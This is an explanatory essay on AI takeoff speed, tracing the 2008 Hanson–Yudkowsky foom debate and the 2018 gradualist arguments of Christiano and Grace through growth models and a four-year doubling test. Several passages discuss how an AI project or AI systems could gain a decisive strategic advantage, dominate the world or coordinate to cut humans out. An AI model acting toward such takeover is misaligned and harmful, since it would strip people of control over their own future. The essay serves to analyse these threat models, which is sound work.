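# Continuous but Fast AI Takeoff: How Later Writers Revised the 2008 Case for Gradual Progress

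## What did the gradualists of 2008 claim?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the mental work people do. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it. Some writers expect a "foom", or local fast takeoff, in which one small project outgrows the rest of the world within days to months. Gradualists hold that AI's power grows through many small steps rather than one decisive jump. Since 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and others have defended a version of gradualism in which these steps could come so quickly that AI goes from modest to overwhelming within a few years. They built partly on the case that the economist Robin Hanson made in 2008 against the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

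People who call a takeoff gradual may mean any of four things. Continuity concerns the size of the steps. Progress is continuous if each new system is only somewhat better than the one before, and a discontinuity is a single advance that delivers many years of progress at the earlier rate. If some measure of performance had been rising by 10 percent a year, a system that raised it 2.6-fold at once would be a ten-year discontinuity. Calendar speed is separate, and writers usually express it as a doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. An economy that grows 4.7 percent a year has a doubling time of 15 years. If a laboratory released a new system every week, each 17 percent better than the last, performance would double every month and grow a thousandfold in ten months, but progress would still be continuous.

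The arrival date is also a separate question, since a takeoff that begins a century from now could still be over in a year. Another question is whether the gains go to one project or spread across the whole economy. A local takeoff might give the project behind it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others, while a global takeoff might be just as quick and produce no such winner. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued mostly about whether takeoff would be local or global, and much later confusion comes from reading their debate as one about speed or dates.

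### The exchange on Overcoming Bias

Hanson, who teaches at George Mason University, and Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated on the blog Overcoming Bias through November and December 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts, reader comments, guest contributions by Carl Shulman and James Miller, and the transcript of a live rematch in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street. LessWrong's page of the same name lists themes ranging from the likelihood of a sudden takeoff to the need for a theory of how to make an AI "friendly".

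Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact and would more likely than not appear within a century. They also thought that people might create it either by programming it directly or by copying human brains into computers. They disagreed about how likely a single hand-coded AI was to go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 percent and understood Yudkowsky to put it above 10 percent.

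Yudkowsky argued from the history of evolution and science. Natural selection produced brains and brains produced science, but neither brains nor science did much to rewrite the process that had produced them. Scientists still work with the brain that the first farmers had. He argued that an AI able to redesign its own code would not have this limit, so each improvement could also make it better at improving itself. Below some threshold of ability, little would happen (he compared it to telling a chimpanzee to rewrite its own brain). Above the threshold, growth would accelerate until the system approached the limits of its hardware. He also pointed out that a human brain has only about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's and much the same design, yet people are enormously more capable. He took this as a sign that the returns to better mind design do not diminish on the way up to human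 level.

Yudkowsky's case for a sudden jump did not require it to happen within days or weeks, provided one project kept the gains to itself. In "What I Think, If Not Why", a late chapter of the collection, he wrote that his argument would still hold if the foom took two years. Hanson remarked that if such an AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year in which to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that they were still discussing a local foom, and that keeping a project secure for two years is hard but not unheard-of.

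### Engelbart's team and the many small insights

Hanson opened the debate on 12 November 2008 with an imaginary company called UberTool. People use tools to improve other tools, sometimes in a loop where A helps improve B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A. Occasionally a set of tools with short, strong loops improves very quickly. These bursts usually run out, and Hanson counted at most three in human history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. UberTool plans to run such a loop in private, selling little beyond a few minor patents, until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

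The next day Hanson gave a real example. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. He understood, long before most people, that computers were unusually well suited to this sort of mutual improvement, and he knew in some detail what the tools would look like. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. Hanson thought this was about as good a start as an UberTool could have. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, the team dispersed, and its tools never seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving the tools.

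Hanson argued in "Friendly Teams" that most tools need a few key insights and then "thousands of small insights", which usually build up across a large community of people who make and use the tools. A small closed team, he thought, cannot generate the small insights fast enough. He did not think that Engelbart had missed some key idea, and he doubted that Engelbart would have gained much from a trip forward in time to see a demo of modern software. He asked why anyone should find a lone self-improving AI more plausible than a lone self-improving toolmaker.

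The failure of Engelbart's team is a single case, so it proves little about how often such teams would fail. Hanson chose it because it was the closest thing he knew to an UberTool plan. Yudkowsky found the comparison baffling. In his comments he proposed another factor, "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input. He thought that this, along with the way early wins build on themselves, explained why human brains took over the planet while Engelbart did not. Hanson was not sure he understood the term, and saw no reason to think AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human tool teams.

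The other half of Hanson's case concerned how far one competitor can pull ahead of the next. In "Friendliness Factors" he listed fifteen things that widen or narrow the gap. It widens when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and narrows when competitors share standards or must buy inputs from rivals. He gave the most weight to information leaks. The more competitors learn about each other's work, the more they copy the best, and the smaller the leader's margin. He argued that the first form of life on Earth seems to have eliminated every trace of any other, and humans left chimpanzees far behind, because a rival species has almost no way to copy a genetic or cultural invention. Knowledge of farming and industry, by contrast, did leak. At Jane Street in 2011 he said that farming spread about half by farmers moving into new land and half by neighbours copying them and interbreeding with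 them.

The case for gradual progress therefore depends heavily on whether innovations leak between AI projects, as they do between firms, and Yudkowsky challenged it on this point. He said at Jane Street that the AI projects of the day wrote their own code and used very little of what other AI projects had learned, much like species, which share genes only among their own members. Hanson expected that to change once AI had paying customers and common standards.

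### Three eras of growth and a fourth

Hanson brought his own forecast to the debate, which he had published five months earlier in the IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*. It begins with diminishing returns. A tractor or a building has thousands of parts, so even a very large gain in one improves the whole only slightly, and most gains come from the people who build and use things rather than from research laboratories. The world economy has more interacting parts than any other human system, so it should improve the most smoothly. Hanson noted that no single technology visibly affected the growth of world output between 1950 and 2003.

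Hanson divided the human past into what he called growth modes, long eras of steady exponential growth with rapid transitions between them.

| Era | Doubling time | Doublings so far | Speed-up over the era before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | 9 | not applicable |
| Farming | about 900 years | 7 | about 250 times |
| Industry | about 15 years | 10 (by 2008) | about 60 times |
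| Hanson's projected next era | a week to a month | none | 60 to 250 times |

The doubling time for the hunting era comes from population growth. Some 10,000 protohumans became about 4 million people over roughly 2 million years, so the population doubled about every quarter of a million years. The transitions to farming and industry each took much less time than one doubling of the era before, a few millennia for farming and a few centuries for industry. Hanson also suggested, much more tentatively, an earlier era in which animal brains grew and, before that, one in which the universe expanded.

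The statistical work behind these figures is a decade older. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted a curve to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. He combined the output of the old mode, x, with that of the new one, y, as C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). When a is 1, the two outputs add up. A large a makes the economy switch abruptly to whichever mode is bigger, and an a near zero makes the transition gradual. He estimated a at 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for the arrival of industry. A natural explanation is that farmers competed with hunters for the same land and labour, whereas factories and farms benefited each other. The fitted curve missed the data by an average of 1.7 percent. A single hyperbola, the curve for growth whose rate keeps rising with size, missed by 10 percent and reached infinity in 2004.

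That fit makes the model look somewhat better supported than it is, because Hanson's series has only two population estimates for the whole period before 10,000 B.C., and the early output figures are themselves inferred from population. The magazine article's projected doubling time of a week to a month also doesn't follow from its own numbers. Dividing 15 years by 60 to 250 gives a range of three months to about three weeks, a good deal slower than projected. Hanson most likely had his earlier model in mind, which treated the industrial era as still only halfway through a slow changeover, with an underlying doubling time of 6.3 years. Dividing that by the same numbers gives roughly 9 to 38 days. The earlier paper projected a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks for the next mode.

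In "The Weak Inside View", Yudkowsky objected to extending a trend past a change in whatever produces it. Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power per dollar, held while human engineers designed the chips, but he saw no reason for it to keep the same pace if the designers were minds that ran a million times faster. He asked whether the causes of the past changeovers were still at work, and how surprised Hanson would be if the series just stopped. Hanson gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that the pattern would not continue roughly as before. He defended his method by saying that thousands of economists had tested its concepts over decades, and Yudkowsky replied that they had tested them only on humans. Two well-documented changeovers are a small sample, and Hanson's numbers deserve less trust than their precision suggests. But Yudkowsky had no numbers of his own,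 and he held that his view was strong enough only for loose, qualitative conclusions.

Hanson argued that machines could start a new era because nothing else would affect a large enough share of the economy. Farming, mining, energy and transport are each a small part of a rich economy, and even a radical advance in nanotechnology would only lower the cost of manufacturing capital, which was under 10 percent of American output. Human time and attention are a much larger part, since wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries. He pictured the jobs people do as a landscape, with the tasks that machines do better lying under a rising sea. The sea had risen slowly for centuries, and machines had mostly raised the value of the tasks still above it. If much of the remaining land were a flat plateau, a small further rise could flood nearly all of it at once.

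Growth would then accelerate for three reasons. Firms could make machine workers as fast as they needed them, whereas people take decades to raise and train, and Hanson thought this alone could double or quadruple growth rates. The cost of those workers would fall as fast as computing costs, far faster than the economy grows. And a larger, faster economy would use and improve more computers, which would bring the costs down faster still. Hanson stressed that the forecast required only that machines do most important mental tasks as well as people do, and did not depend on how quickly machine intelligence improved.

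Because of the plateau, the technology can improve by small degrees while the economy leaves its old trend within a few years. Hanson called the past changeovers "singularities" and wrote that they had come with little warning. He was a gradualist about the parts of the technology and who owns them, but his scenario included a sharp break in the growth rate of the whole economy.

### A late start and a short transition

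In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson estimated the date of the next transition from the number of doublings in each era. If industry lasted about as many doublings as hunting or farming had, the transition was already overdue. If it lasted the 16 doublings that he attributed to the era of brain growth, the transition would come by around 2075. These dates are rough. Six more doublings at 15 years each would end nearer to 2100, and his paper from a decade earlier gave dates from 1963 to 2162, depending on the model and the era he used for comparison. The magazine also strengthened his claim. Hanson noted on his blog that the published opening had him expecting a change more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions, whereas in the last draft he sent, he had written only that there may be one just as dramatic.

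Hanson also estimated a date from the technology he expected to cause the change, whole brain emulation. This means scanning a particular human brain in enough detail to build a computer model that behaves as that brain would. It requires knowing how each type of neuron turns inputs into outputs, but not understanding intelligence. Hanson thought it was the best chance of advanced machine intelligence within a century. He expected computers and scanners to be good enough in a few decades, though the neuron models might take longer. During the debate he estimated that emulation would take two to six decades, arriving between 2028 and 2068. In September 2019 he told interviewers, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk.

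Hanson expected the transition to come late but to be short once it began. He wrote in the magazine that if it were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, relative to the much shorter doubling times involved, the economy would be doubling annually within three years of a noticeable departure from its usual fluctuations, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that. A million-fold is twenty doublings, or one about every five weeks over those two years. A transition as abrupt as the one to farming would go faster. At the end of the debate, in "Wrapping Up", he repeated the point, telling readers to watch, within the coming hundred years, for a changeover that would take several years and leave the world economy growing a hundred to a thousand times as fast.

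"Emulations Go Foom", the longest scenario in Hanson and Yudkowsky, describes how brain emulation might be developed and sold. Once an attempt with a 1 percent chance of success costs less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups try. Most fail within a decade, because few investors tolerate losses for longer. Eventually one project produces a sane, cooperative emulation that is very expensive to run. The news attracts investment, and since there are probably not many different ways to emulate a brain, Hanson did not expect the leader to be much more than a year ahead. The projects then race to cut costs. The first few orders of magnitude come easily, but later gains are small and hard to find. Regulators, marketers and customers need months or years to adjust. The first group to make an emulation may not be the first to sell one, and the first to sell one may not be the first to sell cheaply.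 The winner earns trillions, and its home country might dominate the world as much as Britain once did, but without a strong world government or a powerful cartel, nobody takes over.

Carl Shulman, then commenting on the post, objected to the clause about a cartel. He argued that copies of one carefully chosen, loyal person would share exactly the same aims, making it easy to build a cartel of unprecedented size and cohesion. A state could run the project like the wartime Manhattan Project, test the copies' loyalty to destruction, get billions of person-years of research out of workers sped up a thousandfold or more, and extend its control over the planet. Hanson answered that profit-seeking projects would pick people for sanity and earning power rather than fanatical loyalty, that twins quarrel and ideologues split into factions, and that Shulman's scenario sounded paranoid. This did not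 really refute Shulman's argument. His route to domination requires only a modest lead and an owner who means to use it, not a leap in capability, so Hanson's arguments about small insights do not apply to it.

### Machines not copied from brains

An emulation is a human mind on faster hardware, and Hanson said in the comments that his long scenario assumed no other form of machine intelligence. The scenario therefore does not show what he expected of AI that programmers build without copying a brain. His views on that appear in the posts where he argued directly against Yudkowsky's argument.

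Hanson wrote "AI Go Foom" to summarize Yudkowsky's case after his own request for a proper statement of it went unanswered. According to the summary, a machine can rewrite its source code and redesign its hardware, which people cannot do to their brains, so its intelligence must grow faster than theirs, other things being equal. The faster-growing system would then eventually win, however far behind it started. Yudkowsky responded with his own version, in which growth is flat below a threshold and explosive above it. Hanson thought this version depended on a distinction between improving a product and improving the process that makes products. Growth economists had long studied which changes raise growth rates, and he wanted to see how the new distinction compared with theirs.

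He accepted at face value the view of most veteran AI researchers that success by direct programming was many decades away, so he guessed that emulation would come first.

Hanson's main argument against a lone AI's foom, in "Wrapping Up", separates a system's architecture, meaning its most important and least modular features, from its content, the many small modular pieces it accumulates. If AIs improve mainly by gathering better content, and developers share standards and trade content, the whole AI sector might grow very quickly without any single project getting far ahead. Hanson argued that foom requires architecture to matter most, and that powerful architectural insights must also lie close together, each giving the system just enough extra ability to find the next. He calculated that twenty deep insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would multiply it by about a million,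 which he thought was nowhere near enough for foom.

In "What Core Argument?", Hanson measured power as total capacity to get things done, something like economic output. The world has about ten billion people, so anything able to overpower it must be about ten orders of magnitude more powerful than one person, and a new AI would presumably start far below one person. By his calculation, the AI would need to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or some sixty doublings, within roughly a week. Yudkowsky rejected this calculation. He expected the AI to take some number of years to reach its critical point, then improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it could design nanotechnology, and improve further after that. The two were partly measuring different things, since Yudkowsky cared about the quality of thought and Hanson about output.

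Hanson also objected to the idea that self-improvement must accelerate. He argued that dozens of factors in a real economy speed one another up, yet the usual result is exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate. Anyone who picks two factors that help each other and ignores diminishing returns can derive infinite growth. For a real foom, the loop would have to be much stronger than everything that dampens it. On the dense run of architectural insights, he said he saw in AI research endless permutations of a few recycled ideas, and too much effort going into architectures for systems starved of content. This was his impression after nine years as a computer researcher, and he did not offer a count.

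Yudkowsky pointed out that the sector-wide picture still allows AIs as a group to race ahead of humans. Under "Wrapping Up", he wrote that this is much harder to argue against than AIs racing ahead of each other, and that AIs that did not care about people would find it trivial to agree to write them out of the system. Hanson replied that AIs would rely on institutions such as property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and that it would be far from easy for them to coordinate to exterminate humans while preserving those institutions.

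## What did the 2018 essays claim, and on what arguments?

By 2018 Christiano was defending a forecast close to one that Yudkowsky had told Hanson was hard to argue against, in which AI as a whole races ahead of people but no single project races ahead of the others. On 24 February, Christiano (2018) explained in his blog post *Takeoff speeds* why he expected progress towards AGI to be continuous. The same day, Grace (2018) announced in *Will AI see sudden progress?* a collection of arguments for expecting a sudden jump near AGI, and invited readers to send any she had missed.

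Grace wanted to know whether advanced AI would let a small group of people or AI systems take over the world. She thought a takeover could happen without a sudden advance, but would be less likely without one. She also thought that the debate had changed few minds and that much of the evidence was in personal conversations. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* collects eleven arguments, none of which convinced her that a large jump was more likely for AGI than for technology in general. But many people who had thought about the question gave a local takeoff substantial probability, so she suspected that she was missing something.

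### Weaker AI comes first

Christiano thought that the two camps mostly agreed about what a superintelligent AI would do to the world, and disagreed about the years before anyone builds one. People who expect a fast takeoff think that weaker AI may matter somewhat, but far less than the "real" AGI that follows. They expect economic growth to jump from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent without stopping at 30 percent, and whoever builds the AGI to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Christiano expected people to build very powerful AI before they built incredibly powerful AI. The very powerful kind might raise growth to 50 percent a year, which would double the economy in about 20 months. He thought growth would probably take years, rather than months or decades, to rise from there to 100 percent a year. He therefore expected AGI to arrive in a world that weaker AI had already changed drastically.

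This is why Christiano wrote that a slower takeoff means faster progress. If two worlds both reach superintelligence in 2050, the economy of 2048 still looks ordinary in the fast-takeoff world, while in the slow-takeoff world AI has already been remaking it for several years. At any date shortly before 2050, AI has therefore had more effect in the slow-takeoff world. The comparison works only because both worlds share an end date. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written debate in which Yudkowsky went through the essay passage by passage, he objected that people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence later, so they forecast that AI will change the world later, measured from today. He was right about the phrasing, but Christiano's forecast about the order of events doesn't depend on it.

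Christiano thought it very likely that AI would eventually improve itself at a tremendous pace, in an intelligence explosion. In the 2021 debate he described a point at which AI makes people and machines together twice as good at AI research. The speed of research might double again in another six months, then again in three, and so on.

Christiano argued that the approach to AGI would be continuous. A slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone would build a slightly worse AGI first, and it would affect growth and military power nearly as much as the better one. He thought this pattern had a great track record in the history of technology, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

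The claim about what gets built first is hard to deny, but it is weak unless it specifies how much earlier the precursor comes. Yudkowsky noted that an hour before the first nuclear reactor in Chicago reached criticality, there was a reactor that was almost critical. Such a precursor satisfies the claim but is useless. Christiano's argument therefore requires a precursor that is valuable and comes years earlier. He argued that people try to make AI as useful as possible at every stage, so if a weaker system could earn a fortune, someone would have built it as soon as they could. Most arguments for a jump are attempts to show that this will not hold for AGI in particular.

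In *Hyperbolic growth*, a separate blog post, Christiano also listed how long world output had taken to double, using estimates the economist Brad DeLong compiled in 2006. The doubling that ended around the year 1000 took 1,000 years, and later ones took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, the last ending in 1975. On average, each doubling was about 1.8 times shorter than the one before. Christiano saw this history as one long acceleration, roughly a hyperbola, rather than as Hanson's separate eras of steady growth. The acceleration has since stopped, as the doubling that ended in 1995 took 20 years and the next had already taken longer when he wrote. On Christiano's view, AI would have to restart a trend that broke about half a century ago.

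### The four-year test

Christiano wanted a prediction that could turn out false. He proposed to call a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and he similarly expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling. Doubling in four years takes average growth of about 19 percent a year. "Complete" means that the four years must end before the one year begins. Otherwise any continuous acceleration to a one-year doubling pace would pass the test, because growth would reach a four-year doubling pace first.

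A simple model, which is not Christiano's own, makes the test precise. Let Y be world output, and suppose that its growth rate is proportional to Y^b, where b measures how strongly growth feeds on size:

dY/dt = kY^(1+b)

The time output takes to grow from Y to 2Y is (1 − 2^(−b)) / (kbY^b). Each doubling of output multiplies Y^b by 2^b, so the next doubling takes 1/2^b as long. The doubling just before the first one-year doubling therefore took 2^b years. If b is at most 2, that is four years or less, and the takeoff is slow in Christiano's sense. If b is greater than 2, output has not yet doubled within any four years when the one-year doubling starts.

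| b | Each doubling is shorter than the last by a factor of | Growth in output over the four years before the first annual doubling | Christiano's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 4.7-fold | slow |
| 1 | 2 | 3-fold | slow |
| 2 | 4 | 2-fold | slow, just |
| 3 | 8 | 1.7-fold | fast |

DeLong's figures up to 1975 correspond to a b of about 0.9, and no doubling in that series took less than a third as long as the one before it. If AI brought the economy back to that pattern, the takeoff would pass the test comfortably but still be over soon. With b at 1, a four-year doubling is followed by doublings of two years, one year, six months and so on, and the whole infinite series adds up to eight years. With b at 2, it adds up to five years and four months. Some physical limit would intervene before output became infinite, but a takeoff that passes the test could take the world from 19 percent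 annual growth to that limit within a decade.

Hanson's 2008 forecast is much closer to the threshold of the four-year test. In a passage from his article reproduced by Econlib (2008), an economics website, the economy's doubling time falls from 15 years to one year within three years. Neither Hanson nor Christiano applied the test to this forecast in these essays, but the calculation is short. The four years before the first annual doubling consist of one ordinary year and the three years of transition. If the growth rate rises at a constant rate of about 8 percent a month during the transition and then holds steady, output multiplies by about 2.1 over those four years, and the forecast narrowly passes. If growth instead follows a hyperbola, with most of the acceleration near the end, output multiplies by only about 1.6, and the forecast fails.

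Even the narrow pass depends on growth holding steady at one doubling a year, whereas Hanson thought that a million-fold rise might follow within two years. If the growth rate keeps rising at 8 percent a month, the first twelve months in which output doubles begin about half a year earlier, and output grows by a factor of about 1.6 in the four years before them, so this case fails too. A transition as sudden as the one to farming, which Hanson also considered, would fail by a wider margin. By Christiano's test, then, Hanson, the best-known gradualist of 2008, was probably forecasting a fast takeoff. He was arguing that no single project would pull far ahead of the rest, while the test measures growth in world output, whoever produces it.

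World output is also hard to measure when prices are changing quickly. If AI made half of all goods ten thousand times cheaper to produce and didn't change the other half, measured output would rise little more than if the first half had become ten times cheaper, because the unchanged half would soon account for most spending. AI could therefore transform a large part of life without producing a four-year doubling, and a takeoff that looked gradual to the people living through it might count as fast. And if AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful before it reaches the wider economy, there would be no speedup in output to measure. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay around 5 percent a year until the world ended.

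### Chimpanzees and brain size

Grace began her list of arguments for a jump by asking how often technologies jump at all. In one record of computer chess, for instance, performance jumped in 2007 by just over five years of progress at the earlier rate. She had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years, though she had not finished looking. She excluded measures that begin at zero because the first scooter of any brand, for example, is an infinite improvement on none. A low base rate puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks AGI will be an exception.

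Christiano thought the best argument for an exception was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees, which Yudkowsky had used against Hanson. If a slightly worse AGI resembled a chimpanzee, it would be almost useless, and the step from useless to overwhelming might be short.

Christiano answered that chimpanzees are nearly useless because evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not usefulness. Progress on survival and reproduction was probably smooth, but a trait that isn't being selected for can change suddenly as a side effect, in technology as well as in evolution. AI developers will select for usefulness at every step, so a chimpanzee-sized AI built to do science would look nothing like a chimpanzee. He thought such an AI would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive strategic advantage in 2018. Grace made the same reply and added that much of human success may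 come from groups rather than individuals, through inventions such as language that let people pass on what they learn.

Christiano also limited how much the comparison could prove. If there was at least a one-in-three chance that a gap this wide would open simply because evolution was selecting for something else, then seeing the gap can raise the odds that intelligence comes in sudden lumps by at most a factor of three.

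I think the reply works against anyone who infers a jump directly from the fossil record, but it shows only that the jump has another possible explanation. Some small change in the design of primate brains did produce a mind that could master nuclear physics, and Yudkowsky later emphasized this. The physicist John von Neumann was also far better at inventing things than other people, though his brain was about the same size. Christiano conceded that his reply is a bit weaker for such comparisons between people, because evolution comes closer to selecting people for technical ability than it does chimpanzees.

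A related argument is that brain size was the main thing that changed. Larger brains seem to bring disproportionate gains, so adding computer hardware to an AI might do the same. Grace answered that if extra hardware helped that much, developers would have bought a lot of it long before they reached human level. A sudden leap would require this opportunity to appear suddenly, and she knew of no reason to expect that.

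### One missing insight

Some people who expect a jump think that intelligence depends on a simple idea that nobody has found yet. Grace listed several reasons to suspect that the idea is simple. Evolution found it fairly quickly, and the mental moves needed for the board game Go might cover a large class of other intellectual work. Deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on data, might also be the right idea already and lack only hardware. If so, the remaining work is to buy computers, which would usually mean continuous progress. A jump is more plausible if the idea is still missing.

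Christiano replied that technologies rarely hinge on a single insight. Past AI applications, which he thought the closest comparison, had depended relatively little on key insights. He asked people who disagreed to name the historical examples that best fit their view. Grace pointed out that people have discovered many simple things, yet jumps are rare. She would find the argument compelling only if there were strong reason to think intelligence is unusually simple and evidence that simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

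The reply describes the average technology well but is a weaker guide to AGI, because the dispute is over whether AGI is average. A reader suggested that a fundamentally more efficient algorithm sometimes makes a task that was hopeless on existing computers suddenly easy. Christiano knew of no such case with a significant economic effect, but he wrote that a single one would make him at least more sympathetic to a fast takeoff, and that if they were common his view would probably change a lot.

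### Thresholds

An AI might also cross a threshold of universality, beyond which it can reach any level of ability by learning on its own, given enough time. On this view, a weak AI is like a person with a handicap that slowly shrinks, and the AI takes off when the handicap reaches zero.

Christiano thought this picture was misleading. If universality is very useful, he argued, designers will want it early and will accept a slower or more expensive system to get it. The first universal systems will therefore be slow and bad at most things, and people will improve them gradually. He suspected that researchers could have built a universal AI in 2018 but had not tried because it would have been very slow and universality wasn't important for performance. He thought his reasons for this were too complicated to explain, and he did not base his argument on this suspicion.

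This considerably weakens the idea that universality arrives at the last minute, but it leaves open how long weak universal systems would take to become strong. Yudkowsky found it very plausible that the first universal AI would be less sophisticated than a chimpanzee, and asked what would happen when its developers gave it a hundred times more computing power. Christiano's answer depends on the economics of training, not on universality.

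Grace considered a more general kind of threshold. Boats may improve smoothly, but at some level of seaworthiness they first reach the next island. She doubted that such thresholds produce jumps in value for money, and gave the example of a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets travel faster than 500 metres a second. Gunmakers whose bullets travel at 100 metres a second would then have good reason to spend nearly a hundred times as much to reach 500. When they succeed, bullet speed jumps, but the guns also cost far more, so buyers don't suddenly get much more for their money. Nuclear weapons seem to fit this pattern, since they were a huge jump in explosive power per kilogram but not obviously in explosive power per dollar. Grace called the argument theoretical and said she didn't know how well evidence supported it.

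The argument is a good one when people can see the threshold coming and have time to spend money on reaching it. But if a laboratory crosses by accident a threshold nobody had noticed, it gets the whole gain without spending more than before.

Grace responded to the objection that humans are a special threshold because the world runs on human labour, and an AI slightly better than a person could replace all of it. She answered that people differ widely in skill and that machines will overtake them at different times on different tasks. She would reconsider if the range of human ability turned out to be very narrow.

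### Training, copying and self-improvement

Training an AI takes far more computing than running it afterwards. If training one system takes as much computing as running a million copies of it for a month, whoever finishes the training can then use the same computers to run a million copies. If the system matches a skilled person, they gain the equivalent of a million skilled workers almost immediately.

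Grace thought copying a trained AI system was no different in kind from releasing any other software. A new audio player can reach millions of machines as soon as it is finished, but on each machine it replaces a slightly worse one. Easy copying makes an existing jump larger but cannot create one. She added that she might have missed a stronger version of the training argument that others found compelling.

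Christiano replied that if someone can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could probably have raised half as much to train one that would merely transform it, and made enormous profits for those six months. The same argument applies to military advantage, because a developer who spent less and finished earlier could have used a large lead to seize a rival's assets before the rival finished its own AI.

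This would be decisive if half the money bought roughly half the effect. Yudkowsky noticed that the argument depends mostly on that assumption. If a threshold or a missing insight lies between the cheap system and the expensive one, the cheap system earns little. Christiano's answer on training therefore adds nothing to the case against those other arguments, although it does remove training as a separate cause of a jump. His answer also requires people to be spending heavily already, since a field that spends little can increase its spending a hundredfold in one step. Christiano expected people to see AGI coming and invest heavily. In 2021 he imagined that anyone hoping to leap ahead would be competing with an industry that had put trillions of dollars into research.

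Christiano answered the argument from recursive self-improvement by saying that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Grace noted that self-improvement is not strictly a discontinuity, since each step makes the next a little faster, but a feedback loop that speeds up quickly enough looks much like a jump to people outside it. Like Hanson, she thought that such loops rarely come to dominate the world, and she wanted a positive reason to expect this one to be an exception. Quantitative models showing very rapid growth would have changed her mind.

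Christiano is right about the order of events, but we can infer little from the order alone about how long they take. A feedback loop can go from mediocre to great in a short time, as Yudkowsky argued from the behaviour of nuclear reactors. If the intervals in Christiano's illustration, six months and then three, keep halving, they add up to one year. The length of the takeoff depends on how fast the loop is already running when AI first does half the work. Christiano based his estimate on the pace of progress at the time, when he thought AI took something like a year to become twice as impactful. Later writers built explicit models of the loop.

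### The last person in the process

Another jump could come at the end of automation. If AI does nine tenths of a job instantly and people still do the remaining tenth, the job takes a tenth as long as before. Further improvements to the AI don't shorten the job until it can do the people's share too, at which point output could jump.

Christiano answered that people will not be a sharp bottleneck when firms stop using them. As machines get better at the last tenth of the work, a firm can drop its workers and accept slightly worse results, and many firms will do so as soon as speed is worth more than quality. Just before machines match people exactly, people will be improving the output only modestly.

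Grace also addressed a related argument, that uneven skills could cause sudden progress. By the time a self-driving car is safe enough to drive in all conditions, it might be far better than any human at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety would improve suddenly when such cars became common. She replied that machines usually help people before they replace them, as computer navigation already helps drivers. But she admitted that this isn't true of every ability. For example, a computer's quick reactions can't help a human driver if the computer can't drive safely.

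Christiano's reply depends on the firm being free to trade quality for speed. A hospital may refuse a worse diagnosis however fast it is, and the law may require a human signature. In the 2021 debate, Christiano accepted a version of this point. He thought a hard takeoff very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing. Regulation or distrust could therefore produce a jump even if the technology had improved smoothly.

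Two items on the lists received less complete answers. Some people expect an AI's understanding to "click", passing quickly from grasping very little to grasping nearly everything, because everything in the world is connected. Christiano wrote that he did not yet understand this argument and was unsure whether it had any merit. Grace had heard that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for playing several board games, was a discontinuity, but she had not investigated. She said that if recent AI progress included a substantial jump in something people had been working on, she would think more jumps likely near AGI.

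### The trouble with "slow"

Christiano's name for his position, "slow takeoff", has caused almost as much argument as the position itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used "slow" differently in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to AI Impacts, Bostrom's slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Christiano's slow takeoff could take several years, which makes it moderate by Bostrom's definition.

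Readers who had not studied the four-year test tended to take "slow takeoff" as a claim about dates. In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, a LessWrong user recalled long assuming that a slow takeoff was one that took more calendar time. Christiano's views added to the confusion because he expected takeoff to be both smooth and fairly late. The user weakly expected a smooth takeoff to be faster in calendar time on average. The user also complained that the term was still in use seven years later, and worried that policymakers new to the subject would confuse smoothness with a distant arrival date.

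The user had earlier proposed "smooth" and "sharp", but also accepted "soft" and "hard", which have a longer history and sound less like "short". *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a summary of the 2021 debate, used "soft" or "gradualist" for Christiano's side and "hard" or "catastrophist" for Yudkowsky's. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away.

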